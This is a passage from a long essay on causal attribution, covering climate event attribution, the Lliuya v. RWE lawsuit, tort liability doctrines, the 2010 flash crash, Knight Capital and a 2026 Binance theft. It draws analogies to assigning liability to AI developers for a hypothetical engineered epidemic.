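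The Russian study by Otto and colleagues used a different baseline. It compared the 1960s with a later decade. Humans were already influencing the climate somewhat in the 1960s, so the results are for warming since then from any source. The model's temperatures for the region were also 3°C too high and had to be corrected. For these reasons, Otto and colleagues called their results "illustrative only".

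They checked the results against temperatures observed since 1950. From the observations alone, they estimated that a July as hot as 2010's would come about once in 1,000 years without the warming trend and about once in 250 years with it. By both methods, warming made the heatwave roughly three or four times as likely, but their estimates of how common such a heatwave now is differ by a factor of about eight.

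### Necessary but not sufficient

Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, argued that climate scientists needed a definition of "cause". They proposed the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, plus the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient. With Otto's return times, p1 is 1/33 and p0 is 1/99:

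| Warming was... | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 1 − p0/p1 | 67% |
| Sufficient | 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) | 2% |
| Both | p1 − p0 | 2% |

(If a formula gives a negative number, the probability is zero.)

Counts make the formulas easier to follow. Out of 9,900 Julys, 100 would have a heatwave like that of 2010 in the 1960s climate, and 300 would in the 2000s climate. If the 300 include the original 100, warming was necessary for the other 200, or 67% of the heatwaves. Warming would produce a heatwave in 200 of the 9,800 Julys that had no such heatwave in the 1960s climate, so the probability that it is sufficient is 2%. The same 200 are also 2% of all 9,900 Julys, which is the probability that warming is both necessary and sufficient.

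Warming is rarely sufficient because a heatwave also needs a blocking pattern, and most Julys don't have a strong and lasting one. Hannart and colleagues give the example of someone who fires a gun in a public place that looks deserted and hits a person a kilometer away. The victim would be unhurt without the shot, so the probability of necessity is close to 1. A bullet fired that far hardly ever hits anybody, so the probability of sufficiency is close to zero, but a court would still convict the shooter.

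They suggest that judges should care mostly about necessity and policymakers mostly about sufficiency. For rare disasters, a policymaker would be wrong to dismiss a 2% probability. If every such heatwave killed 55,000 people, an extra two percentage points of annual risk would mean about 1,100 more expected deaths a year.

Necessity is also easier to estimate here than sufficiency. With the return times of 1,000 and 250 years, the probability of necessity is 75%, close to the 67% from the simulations, while the probability of sufficiency falls from 2% to 0.3%.

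The formulas need two assumptions. The first is exogeneity, which means that nothing else that affects the event also affects whether the cause is present. Hannart and colleagues illustrate the problem with a barometer. Low air pressure causes both rain and a falling needle, so rain often follows a falling needle, but pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain. Climate models avoid this problem because researchers set the greenhouse gas levels themselves. Data on real AI users would still have it. If people who plan attacks are more likely than others to use chatbots, then chatbot users will commit more attacks even if chatbots don't help them.

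The other assumption, monotonicity, is that the cause never prevents the event. In the example, this means all 100 of the original heatwaves must also occur in the warmer climate. In *Probabilities of causation of climate changes*, Hannart and Naveau (2017) consider both assumptions reasonable for outside influences on the climate.

Monotonicity is hard to take literally for a particular month, though, because small differences in the atmosphere grow within weeks. If the climate had stopped warming in the 1960s, July 2010 would have had quite different weather, with only the usual 1-in-99 chance of such a heatwave. The probability that this particular heatwave would not have happened without the warming would then be about 99%. But the same reasoning would make nearly anything that disturbed the air decades earlier a but-for cause. The 67% is more useful because it is based on how often such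 heatwaves happen, not on the accidents that put one in July 2010.

### Choosing the event

Hannart and colleagues admit that the measure and threshold that define an event are "to a large extent arbitrary". Hannart and Naveau show how much this choice matters using a heatwave in Argentina in December 2013. If the event is defined as a temperature at least as high as the one observed, human influence on the climate was probably necessary but far from sufficient. If the threshold is low enough, the event becomes common with or without human influence, which is then close to sufficient but no longer necessary.

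One could choose the threshold that gives the highest probability that human influence was both necessary and sufficient for the event. This works well for global warming since the industrial revolution, where the probability reaches 95%, because a moderate warming trend is nearly certain with human influence and very rare without it. For the Argentine heatwave, the highest probability is 35%, and it requires a threshold so low that the event barely counts as a heatwave.

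The definition of the event affected the Russian results too. Rahmstorf and Coumou counted any new record, even by a tenth of a degree, while Otto and colleagues counted only heatwaves as severe as that of 2010. Rahmstorf and Coumou also noted that the share due to warming is slightly larger for a 130-year record than for a 100-year record, because a stable climate would break the longer record less often.

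Someone who wanted a high figure for AI's contribution could define the event as "an epidemic in which the attackers followed a chatbot's instructions". AI would then be necessary for every such epidemic by definition. Defining it as "an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people" avoids this problem because that definition doesn't mention the suspected cause.

People also tend to choose which event to study after it has happened. Otto and colleagues point out that the region they studied covers less than 1% of the world's land, so a heatwave that comes once in 250 years in any one such region could occur somewhere every few years. A striking disaster with AI in its history may likewise be one of many that could have happened, and by itself it is weak evidence that such disasters have become more common.

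### Taking the weather as given

Some climate scientists think estimating the odds is often the wrong approach. *Attribution of climate extreme events* (Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd, 2015) argues that climate models predict temperature and moisture much better than winds and storm tracks. It proposes taking the weather pattern as given and asking how warming changed its effects, which is known as the storyline approach.

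Trenberth and colleagues apply this approach to Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York in 2012. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had rerun its forecasts from five days before landfall, replacing the actual ocean temperatures off the coast with normal ones, which were 1 to 1.5°C cooler. The storm followed almost the same track, but with the actual temperatures its winds were 3.6 meters per second faster and it dropped 35% more rain. Trenberth and colleagues attribute only a third to a half of the extra ocean warmth to human activity, so the human contribution to the rain was smaller than 35%.

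The storm also arrived on seas that global warming had raised by about 19 centimeters. Trenberth and colleagues think it quite possible that the subways and tunnels would otherwise have stayed dry. If so, climate change would have cost tens of billions of dollars in this one storm. A modest increase in the size of an event can be a but-for cause of most of the damage if it carries the water over a barrier.

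They complain that the usual method misses real effects. It starts by assuming that climate change had no influence and requires new evidence of an influence for each kind of event. When the weather varies a lot and there are few simulations, that evidence often doesn't appear, and newspapers then report that climate change was not to blame.

After floods in Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013, a study by Martin Hoerling, who had also worked on the Russian heatwave with Dole, found that climate change had probably made such heavy rain less likely. Trenberth and colleagues replied that the study's model was too coarse to reproduce the storm and that it did not cover where the moisture came from. The sea west of Mexico had been more than 1°C warmer than normal, and the air over Denver held record amounts of water vapor for September. They thought neither was likely to have occurred without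 climate change.

The storyline approach can make the opposite mistake. Otto (2017), in *Attribution of Weather and Climate Events*, answers that changes in atmospheric circulation can offset or even reverse the effect of extra heat and moisture. If warming makes a weather pattern rarer but each occurrence wetter, a storyline study will attribute every flood to warming even when the total number of floods has fallen. Risser and colleagues note that storyline studies can estimate only the change in an event's magnitude, not in its probability.

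In the imagined epidemic, a storyline study would take the attack as given. It would estimate how many deaths the social media posts added and how many the faster vaccine prevented. If AI also helped police stop four similar plots, or helped four other groups start their own, the study would not count them. That may be acceptable for a lawsuit about this epidemic, but a government deciding whether to restrict AI models would need to know about those other plots.

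### When the event is too rare to count

The most damaging events are so rare that even thousands of simulations contain few of them. Researchers therefore fit a curve to less extreme events and extend it. The shape of the curve's far end, called the tail, can determine the answer.

Kiriliouk and Naveau (2019) compare two shapes of probability distribution in *Climate Extreme Event Attribution Using Multivariate Peaks-over-Thresholds Modeling and Counterfactual Theory*. Under a bell curve, probabilities fall so fast that the most extreme events in the warmer world are almost impossible in the cooler one, so the probability of necessity approaches 100% as the event gets more extreme. With a heavy tail, probabilities fall more slowly, and even very extreme events remain possible in the cooler world. In their example with an equally heavy tail in both worlds, the probability of necessity levels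 off below 100%.

A heavy tail would also shrink the difference between the change in size and the change in frequency that reconciled the two Russian studies. Suppose an epidemic twice as deadly is half as likely. If AI-spread misinformation made every epidemic 20% deadlier, the number of epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people would rise by only 20%, whereas under a bell curve it could triple.

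Li and Castro-Camilo show that statistical assumptions can even affect whether human influence seems to raise or lower the risk. They used three statistical models to analyze simulations of winter rain at 433 places in Europe, with and without human influence on the climate. The first model assumes that neighboring places stay just as likely to have extreme rain together however extreme the rain gets, and its results suggested that human influence had reduced the risk overall. The second lets this connection weaken as the rain gets more extreme, and its results suggested an increase. The third gave results mostly close to zero.

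Li and Castro-Camilo trust the second model more than the first because it better matched how often extreme rain fell in neighboring places at the same time. They could check this because they had thousands of days of simulated rain from each world. No such data exist for AI-assisted epidemics, so two forecasters who disagree about the tail have little evidence to settle their disagreement.

### What AI attribution lacks

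Climate scientists can simulate a world without greenhouse gas emissions because the laws of physics would be the same in it. They can also check a model against decades of real weather before they trust it to simulate that world. But people would behave differently in a world without AI. The attackers might hire a virologist, spend another year on the laboratory work or give up, and no equations predict which they would do.

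They also have many comparable events. Moscow has July temperature data going back to 1880. After their work on Moscow, Rahmstorf and Coumou analyzed 150,000 temperature series from around the world and found that heat records over the previous ten years were five times as frequent as they would be in a stable climate. There is no similarly large set of engineered epidemics against which to test an estimate for one.

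Answering a storyline question takes less information. To estimate how many lives the four-month head start on a vaccine saved in the imagined epidemic, epidemiologists would need a model of how the virus spread, but not an estimate of how often people attempt such attacks.

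## Lliuya v. RWE: liability when thousands of parties contributed

Event attribution compares the actual climate with one that humans did not change. A court needs a narrower comparison, because a claimant has to sue a particular defendant. In November 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz in the Peruvian Andes, sued the German energy company RWE in its home city of Essen. His house stands about 25 kilometers from Palcacocha, a glacial lake that has flooded the region before. He asked RWE to pay a percentage of the cost of flood protection equal to its share of the world's industrial emissions, which he put at 0.47% and later at 0.38%. That came to about €17,000.

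Klein and Peters (2025), in *Das Ende der Verantwortungslosigkeit*, set out the chain of causation he had to prove. RWE's power plants release greenhouse gases, which build up in the atmosphere and warm the planet. The warming melts the glaciers above the lake, the lake grows until it threatens to overflow, and a flood wave then reaches his property. (Germanwatch, the environmental group that backed the lawsuit, published their account.)

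### Two courts, two but-for tests

In December 2016 the Regional Court of Essen dismissed the claim. According to Ashurst's *Greenwatch*, the judges reasoned that the flood risk would exist even if RWE had emitted nothing, and that because everyone's emissions mix in the air, nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular emitter. This reasoning would excuse every emitter, since each could truthfully say that the glacier would have melted without its emissions. By Lliuya's figures, even the largest emitter in the world accounts for less than 3.6% of the total.

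The Higher Regional Court of Hamm disagreed and let the case go ahead in 2017. It inspected the site in 2022 and gave judgment on 28 May 2025. According to Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025), the court held that every emission adds to climate risks wherever it comes from, so the risk to the house would be slightly lower without RWE's emissions.

Both courts applied a but-for test. The Essen court asked whether the risk would still exist without RWE's emissions, while the Hamm court asked whether it would still be as large. The Hamm test works when each tonne emitted adds a little to the harm. It works less well for harms with a threshold, such as flooding that occurs only if a wave clears a dam.

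If every contribution counts as a cause, every driver of a car is a cause of the flood. German law avoids this with an "adequacy" test, which excludes causes that are too trivial or too remote. RWE argued that its 0.38% share of emissions was trivial. The court compared RWE with other emitters and noted that it ranked 23rd of the 81 largest and had emitted about a tenth as much as the biggest. A private individual's emissions would be far too small to count. The court also found that a company like RWE could have foreseen the effects of its emissions since the mid-1960s, and that government permits did not oblige a Peruvian homeowner to tolerate those effects.

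Judging an emitter's size by comparison with other emitters has the odd consequence that if a million small firms had produced the same emissions, the same glacier would have melted, but none of them would have been big enough to sue.

### Why he lost

Lliuya lost on the last step of the causal chain, the threat to his own house. Under section 1004 of the German Civil Code, an owner can act against a threat to his property only if the threat is serious and concrete. The court's experts put the chance of any floodwater reaching the house in the next 30 years at about 1%, or roughly one in 3,000 per year. According to the court's press release, which EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025) reproduces in part, the water would also be only a few centimeters deep and too slow to endanger the building.

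Verfassungsblog criticizes that estimate. The experts considered ice avalanches and glacier collapses as triggers for a flood but left out rockfalls. They also assumed that past frequencies would continue, although the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects such triggers to become more common as mountain permafrost thaws. Lliuya's own expert wanted to raise the figure by a "climate factor", but the court refused because there were no local permafrost data. The lack of local data seems a weak reason to assume no change. But a higher probability might not have saved the claim if the water really would be that shallow.

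People still disagree about the ruling's value as precedent. RWE (2025) said in its press release that the attempt to create a precedent had failed. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) points out that the Hamm court's arguments for holding large emitters liable are not binding, since the court did not need them to dismiss the case. According to Verfassungsblog, these arguments take up 60 of the judgment's 139 pages, and lower courts are likely to pay attention to them. Higher courts in Munich and Stuttgart have reached the opposite conclusion in suits against carmakers, though those claimants relied on personal rights rather than property.

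### How courts repair the but-for test

Other courts had already dealt with the threshold problem. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), two fires joined, one of them started by a locomotive, and Wisconsin's supreme court made the railway pay for all the timber they destroyed. The solution described earlier for the burning house is the NESS test, short for *necessary element of a sufficient set*. The legal scholar Richard Wright later gave the test its best-known form.

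Wright's own example fits pollution better than the fire example does. Seven factories each put one unit of waste into a river, and five units are enough to cause the harm. No factory is a but-for cause, because the other six units would still cause the harm. But each factory is a necessary part of some group of five that is just enough to cause it, so all seven are causes under the NESS test. The test doesn't determine which of them should pay or how much.

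In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed the same workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Scientists could not determine whose fibers were responsible, so no worker could prove that any one employer had probably caused his illness. Britain's House of Lords held that it was enough to prove that an employer had materially increased the risk.

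That left the question of how to divide the damages. Under joint liability, each wrongdoer owes the victim the whole sum and can then try to recover part of it from the others. The Supreme Court of Texas took this approach in *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952), where salt water from two companies' pipelines killed the fish in a small lake. Under proportional liability, each wrongdoer owes only its own share. The House of Lords chose this rule for asbestos employers in *Barker v Corus* (2006), but Parliament restored joint liability for mesothelioma within three months. The two rules differ most when a wrongdoer has gone bankrupt or disappeared, as many asbestos employers had, because proportional liability leaves the victim, rather than the remaining defendants, to bear the missing share.

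In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, decades earlier, to prevent miscarriage. Around 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and Sindell could not tell which company had made her mother's pills. California's supreme court allowed her to sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its share of sales unless it could prove that it had not made those pills.

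### Three factories and a fish farm

Suppose factories A, B and C release 45, 35 and 20 barrels of a chemical into a lake and kill $10 million worth of farmed fish. In one version of this example, any 50 barrels are enough to kill the fish. Without A there would still be 55 barrels, without B 65 and without C 80, so none of the three is a but-for cause. All three pass the NESS test, because any two of them together release more than 50 barrels and no factory releases that much alone.

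In another version, a single contaminated barrel killed all the fish and nobody knows whose it was. The chances that it came from A, B or C are 45%, 35% and 20%. No factory is more likely than not to be responsible, so under the ordinary burden of proof the farm again gets nothing. To apply market-share liability, suppose also that nobody recorded how many barrels each factory lost, but that A, B and C have 50%, 30% and 20% of the chemical's sales.

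| Rule | A owes | B owes | C owes | Farm gets if C is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for, either version | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| NESS with joint liability (any 50 barrels) | Up to $10m | Up to $10m | Up to $10m | $10m |
| *Fairchild* with joint liability (one bad barrel) | Up to $10m | Up to $10m | Up to $10m | $10m |
| Proportional liability, either version | $4.5m | $3.5m | $2m | $8m |
| Market share (one bad barrel, no records) | $5m | $3m | $2m | $8m |

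(The farm never collects more than $10 million in total.)

A pays half a million dollars more under market share liability than under proportional liability, because sales only approximate the number of barrels in the lake. The court in *Sindell* accepted this kind of error because it expected a company's total payments over many lawsuits to roughly match the harm its own pills had caused.

Lliuya asked for proportional liability, which let him sue RWE alone but only for its 0.38% share. To cover the whole cost, he would have needed about 260 companies of RWE's size. There aren't that many, and the Hamm court's size test excludes most of the smaller contributors. Joint liability would have let him recover the whole cost from RWE, but few courts would consider it fair to make a company with such a small share pay for everyone else's emissions.

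### From one company to one heatwave

Lliuya relied on a simple count of emissions. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, tried to estimate the damage in dollars from a single company's emissions. They ran a simplified climate model about 1,000 times with all historical emissions, and again after subtracting one company's. They then estimated how much cooler the five hottest days of each year would have been in every region, and applied a statistical relationship between extreme heat and economic growth. They describe the comparison as a but-for test.

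By this method, emissions from 111 fossil fuel companies cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's emissions caused about 0.025°C of warming and $1.98 trillion of the losses (range $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion). Each percentage point of historical emissions added about $834 billion in losses. Very roughly, RWE's 0.24% of all carbon dioxide emissions would correspond to $200 billion.

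The estimates are less certain for single events. Chevron's estimated contribution to the 2010 Russian heatwave is a loss of $2.8 billion, but the range runs from a loss of $7.7 billion to a gain of $1 billion. A judge could find that Chevron probably harmed Russia that summer, but with little confidence about the amount.

The amount also depends on the starting date. A company with 5% of emissions is responsible for $4.2 trillion if the count begins in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it begins in 1990, when scientists were reaching a consensus on climate change. Callahan and Mankin leave that choice to the courts. They exclude the economic benefits of fossil fuels, and their figures cover only extreme heat. Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* notes that victims of Hurricane Helene in North Carolina could not easily use the same framework.

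Another objection is that Callahan and Mankin count the emissions from burning a company's products as the company's own, although the drivers and power stations that burned the fuel were also but-for causes of those emissions. A study of the drivers' and power stations' contributions could attribute the same damage to them, and the shares would then add up to more than 100%, as with smoking and asbestos.

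Shares can fail to add up even without such double counting. Suppose there are three equal emitters, and the yearly chance of a severe heatwave is zero with none of them, 1% with one, 4% with two and 9% with all three. Removing one of the three lowers the chance from 9% to 4%, so each seems responsible for five percentage points, or 15 in total. Adding one emitter when there are none raises the chance by only one point, or three in total for all three emitters. Averaging five and one gives each emitter three points, which add up to the full nine.

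*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) used this averaging to divide responsibility for 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 among 180 fossil fuel and cement producers and other sources. It excluded one more heatwave because the parts did not add up to the total. The 180 producers account for 57% of all human carbon dioxide emissions since 1850 and about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity. If Lliuya had sued all of them for their shares of emissions, he would have recovered little more than half of his costs.

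The heatwave study's most quoted finding is that each producer, even the smallest, made at least 16 of the 213 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. Saudi Aramco did this for 51 of them. But Carbon Brief's *Study links world’s top oil and gas firms* also reports that Saudi Aramco made the 213 heatwaves only 0.04°C hotter on average.

The huge multiples come from dividing by a pre-industrial probability close to zero. Suppose the yearly chance of a heatwave was one in a billion before industrialization and is one in 100 today. A company responsible for a thousandth of the increase has added a chance of one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original probability. Yet without that company, 99.9% of today's risk would remain.

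Quilcaille and colleagues conclude that a producer's emissions alone would have made these heatwaves possible. This does not follow from their method, because half of the average is calculated for a world in which everyone else has also emitted. In the three-emitter example, one emitter alone produces a 1% chance, but the method attributes three percentage points to it.

The estimates are also uncertain. Quilcaille and colleagues' central estimate is that climate change as a whole made 55 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, but the number of such heatwaves could be from 7 to 158. Scientific American attributes much of the uncertainty to the rarity of the most extreme heatwaves. It also quotes Karsten Haustein, a climate scientist who reviewed the paper, as saying "we absolutely can allocate blame". Quilcaille was more careful, telling *Nature* that as a scientist he could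 not assign legal responsibility, according to Gizmodo's *Study Directly Links Emissions from Fossil Fuel Producers to Devastating Heatwaves*. Gizmodo adds that, as of September 2025, no court had penalized an emitter for causing climate change.

### Claims between states

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states owe each other over climate change. As HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world* explains, the court rejected some governments' argument that causation is impossible to prove in so diffuse a process, but it also refused to presume causation. Establishing a breach doesn't require proof of damage, but a state that wants compensation has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss.

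To prove that link, a claimant must show that climate change contributed to the event or trend, and then how much of the damage is attributable to a particular state or group of states. The court conceded that the link is "more tenuous" than for local pollution, as quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). But Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations* notes that a state cannot escape responsibility just because others contributed. The court's opinion sets no minimum share and no formula for dividing compensation, so a state with 0.38% of emissions still cannot tell from it what it owes.

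### Carbon dioxide and chatbots

An AI developer could use RWE's defense almost word for word, as in the example of the five chatbots. The Hamm judgment suggests the reply that a small share of the total can still be large compared with other contributors' shares.

However, dividing liability by share of emissions makes sense for carbon because a tonne emitted in Essen warms Huaraz as much as a tonne emitted in Texas. Answers from AI models are not interchangeable in this way. Suppose one company handles 40% of the world's chatbot conversations and its model refused to help the attackers in the imagined epidemic, while a company with 1% supplied the missing laboratory step. A market-share rule would charge the first company 40 times as much as the second. Using shares of revenue or computing power would have the same problem, because they don't measure help given to attackers either.

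At least one court has refused to apply market-share liability to a product comparable to AI. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns sued the manufacturers for negligent marketing. New York's highest court rejected market-share liability because guns are not identical, the companies had not all marketed them the same way, and investigators can often identify the maker of a particular gun. Chat logs could likewise identify the AI model that helped, and a court would then not need market shares.

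The carbon analogy is a better fit for the bad medical advice in the imagined epidemic. If thousands of similar posts on several platforms persuaded people to skip masks, perhaps no single post or platform made a difference. The number of people each platform reached would measure its contribution, but much more roughly than tonnes of carbon measure an emitter's, because some posts are far more persuasive than others.

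The chain of causation also differs in AI cases. The Hamm court described the path from RWE's chimneys to the lake as nearly linear and physically calculable. After the carbon dioxide is emitted, the glacier melts without any further human decision. Laboratory advice from a chatbot causes harm only if somebody decides to use it, and a court may treat that decision as breaking the chain.

Unlike most plaintiffs, Lliuya also asked for money before any harm had occurred. Someone could similarly sue AI developers to make them help pay for screening orders of genetic material. With the invented figure of 3% per decade, the chance of a large deliberate epidemic in the next 30 years is about 9%, well above the 1% risk that was too low for Lliuya's claim to succeed. But he had to prove a danger to his own house, and any one person's chance of being among the 200,000 dead is far below 1%. Legislators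 don't have to show that a particular person is at risk. Vermont has passed a law to make fossil fuel companies contribute to the costs of climate change without each victim having to sue.

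## The 2010 flash crash and the 2026 Binance theft: automation inside financial losses

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was better documented than the asbestos and climate cases, where missing records caused much of the trouble. Regulators could see every trade in the market where the crash began, yet people still disagree about what caused it. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the Dow Jones index of large American companies dropped nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close 348 points down. The steepest part of the fall and most of the recovery took less than half an hour.

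### From 2:32 to 2:51 p.m.

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that autumn. Traders had been nervous all day about European government debt, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which press reports identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it held. E-Minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index.

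The company left the selling to an algorithm, a simple rule that few people would now call AI. According to the regulators' summary in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the algorithm was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had once spread a sale of this size over more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

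High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding anything for long, were among the first buyers, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Then they began selling too. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the price of the futures fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, often with each other, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators compared this to passing a hot potato.

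The hot-potato trading mattered because the algorithm sold more whenever volume rose. It was set to sell 9% of volume, so those 27,000 trades led to a target of roughly another 2,400 contracts, although the traders had bought only a net 200.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safety mechanism at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, while the algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

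Ordinary shares had a separate crisis. Many firms' trading systems had paused because prices were moving strangely, and some firms stopped trading. Hardly any real offers were left, so computers matched orders with placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use. As a result, a few shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

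### "One big, bad trade" or "no one culprit"

On 1 October 2010, The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010), drawing on the SEC-CFTC report, attributed the crash in its headline to "One big, bad trade". The same day, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded from the same report, in the statement *Crash Cart*, that there was "no one culprit". A columnist in WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* was disappointed that the regulators had traced the crash to a single trade.

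CME Group, which runs the E-Mini market, objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm was running. The second figure is a poor defense because the seller had set the algorithm to sell about 9% of the volume, so the figure would have been much the same however much damage the sale did. The first isn't much better, since the sale's effect depended on how many people were willing to buy at 2:45, not on how many contracts changed hands that morning.

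A stronger objection is that the algorithm's selling was not enough by itself to push the market down, even at that speed. According to the regulators' figures, it had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, when the price hit bottom, and it sold the other 40,000 or so while the price was steadying or rising.

It could still have been a but-for cause, depending on the baseline. The company had an ordinary reason to sell, so the fairer comparison is probably with the same sale spread over five hours, not with no sale. The slower sale would probably not have caused a crash, but the earlier slow sale can't prove this because it happened in a different market on a different day.

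In a 2017 article in the *Journal of Finance*, Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun studied E-Mini trading records for 6 May and the three days before. They identified 16 high-frequency traders among more than 15,000 accounts. Those 16 traded in much the same way during the crash as they had earlier in the week, and the researchers concluded that they had made the crash worse but had not started it. On a quiet day, a fast trader who sells just before the price drops costs slower traders a little money. When a huge seller is in the market, selling this way uses up the remaining buyers sooner.

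An investigator who looked only for something unusual about that afternoon would therefore have missed them, because they were behaving as usual. The sale was unusual, which probably helps to explain why so many headlines were about it.

### Trigger, amplifier and background condition

Three more terms help describe the flash crash. A trigger starts an event at a particular moment. An amplifier makes the event bigger once it has begun. A background condition exists beforehand and makes the system easier to disrupt.

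| Role | On 6 May 2010 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Background condition | Worried traders, few buyers | Shares were falling before 2:32 and closed lower |
| Trigger | The rapid automated sale | The steep fall began minutes later |
| Amplifier | Hot-potato trading, buyers withdrawing | The fall stopped after a five-second pause, though the sale continued |

The evidence for the amplifier is the best of the three, because the pause was close to an experiment. It interrupted everybody's trading for a moment and left the big seller in place afterward. (It also gave human traders and new buyers time to react, so it doesn't isolate the high-frequency traders.)

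Any of the three, or all of them at once, can be a but-for cause. The terms are useful because they suggest different remedies. Regulators can't prevent bad news from Europe, and there will always be large sellers, but regulators can slow down an amplifier. After the crash, they introduced trading pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too fast. In the imagined epidemic, the posts against masks are an amplifier because they can cause deaths only once a virus is spreading.

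In April 2015, five years after the crash, British police arrested a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. Sarao used software to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept, a practice called spoofing. The fake orders make other traders think that many people want to sell, and the price falls. American authorities alleged that on 6 May 2010 his orders came to between $170 million and $200 million, at least a fifth of all the E-Mini sell orders on display. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

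The CFTC alleged only that Sarao had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash, and even that contribution is hard to measure. He switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and he had spoofed on many other days without a crash. His spoofing was therefore a background condition at most. Yet newspapers called him the "flash crash trader", which fits the experiment on the fictional bank theft, where people gave the higher rating to whoever chose the harmful means.

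### A loss with one obvious cause

Attribution in finance is sometimes clearer. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital started using new software meant for eight servers, but a technician had forgotten to install it on one. On that server, customers' orders triggered old code that the firm had stopped using years earlier. The server didn't check whether orders had already been filled, so it kept sending new ones. In 45 minutes Knight made about four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

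The case is so clear because the other seven servers, which handled the same kind of orders in the same market that morning, had the right software and worked. Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new software from those seven, which promptly started to fail as well. Investigators rarely get to compare how the same machines behave with and without the suspected cause.

Even here, the loss had but-for causes besides the faulty installation. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading opened, and nobody acted on them. The SEC penalized the firm for its weak controls. Still, the baseline was clearly the correct software on all eight servers.

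A future crash that involves AI will probably resemble the events of 2010 more than those of 2012. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. AI would then amplify a crash. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked common definitions and comparable data. Trading records may show that a program placed an order, but usually not what kind of model it used. A regulator could therefore have every trade on file and still not know which ones involved AI, whereas the researchers who studied the insulators had a questionnaire that recorded who smoked.

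### The Binance theft, step by step

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. Binance published its first account of the attack on 3 November:

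| Date | Step | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| June | A wallet engineer downloads a tampered developer tool, and the hackers learn who else works on the wallets | The engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool |
| September | Fake recruiters persuade a second engineer to download a "coding test" that contains malware | Perhaps faked photos or video, but nobody has shown this |
| 20 October | The hackers take over the systems of two wallet developers | They used an internal Binance AI tool |
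| 29 October | They use stolen credentials to empty wallets | None reported |
| Afterward | They launder the money | Automated, but probably not by an AI agent |

The headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) picks the first row. (Vibe coding means letting an AI model write software from plain instructions.) This is a weak choice because the tampered download was Homebrew, a common tool for installing software, and the engineer got it by clicking on a malicious ad. The engineer was on that page because of the AI coding tool, much as the train was beside the falling tree because it had been speeding. Binance also found the infection and replaced the computer. The hackers kept only information about the engineer's job and colleagues, which they might have found elsewhere.

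AI's role in the September step is less certain. Landymore speculates that the fake recruiters' personal photos and videos were AI-generated, but says this is unclear. Landymore reports that the follow-up interview took place over text, while Constantin mentions a video call with the supposed chief executive. If there was a call, investigators would want to know whether the face on it was real, although fake recruiters were deceiving people long before AI could fake a face.

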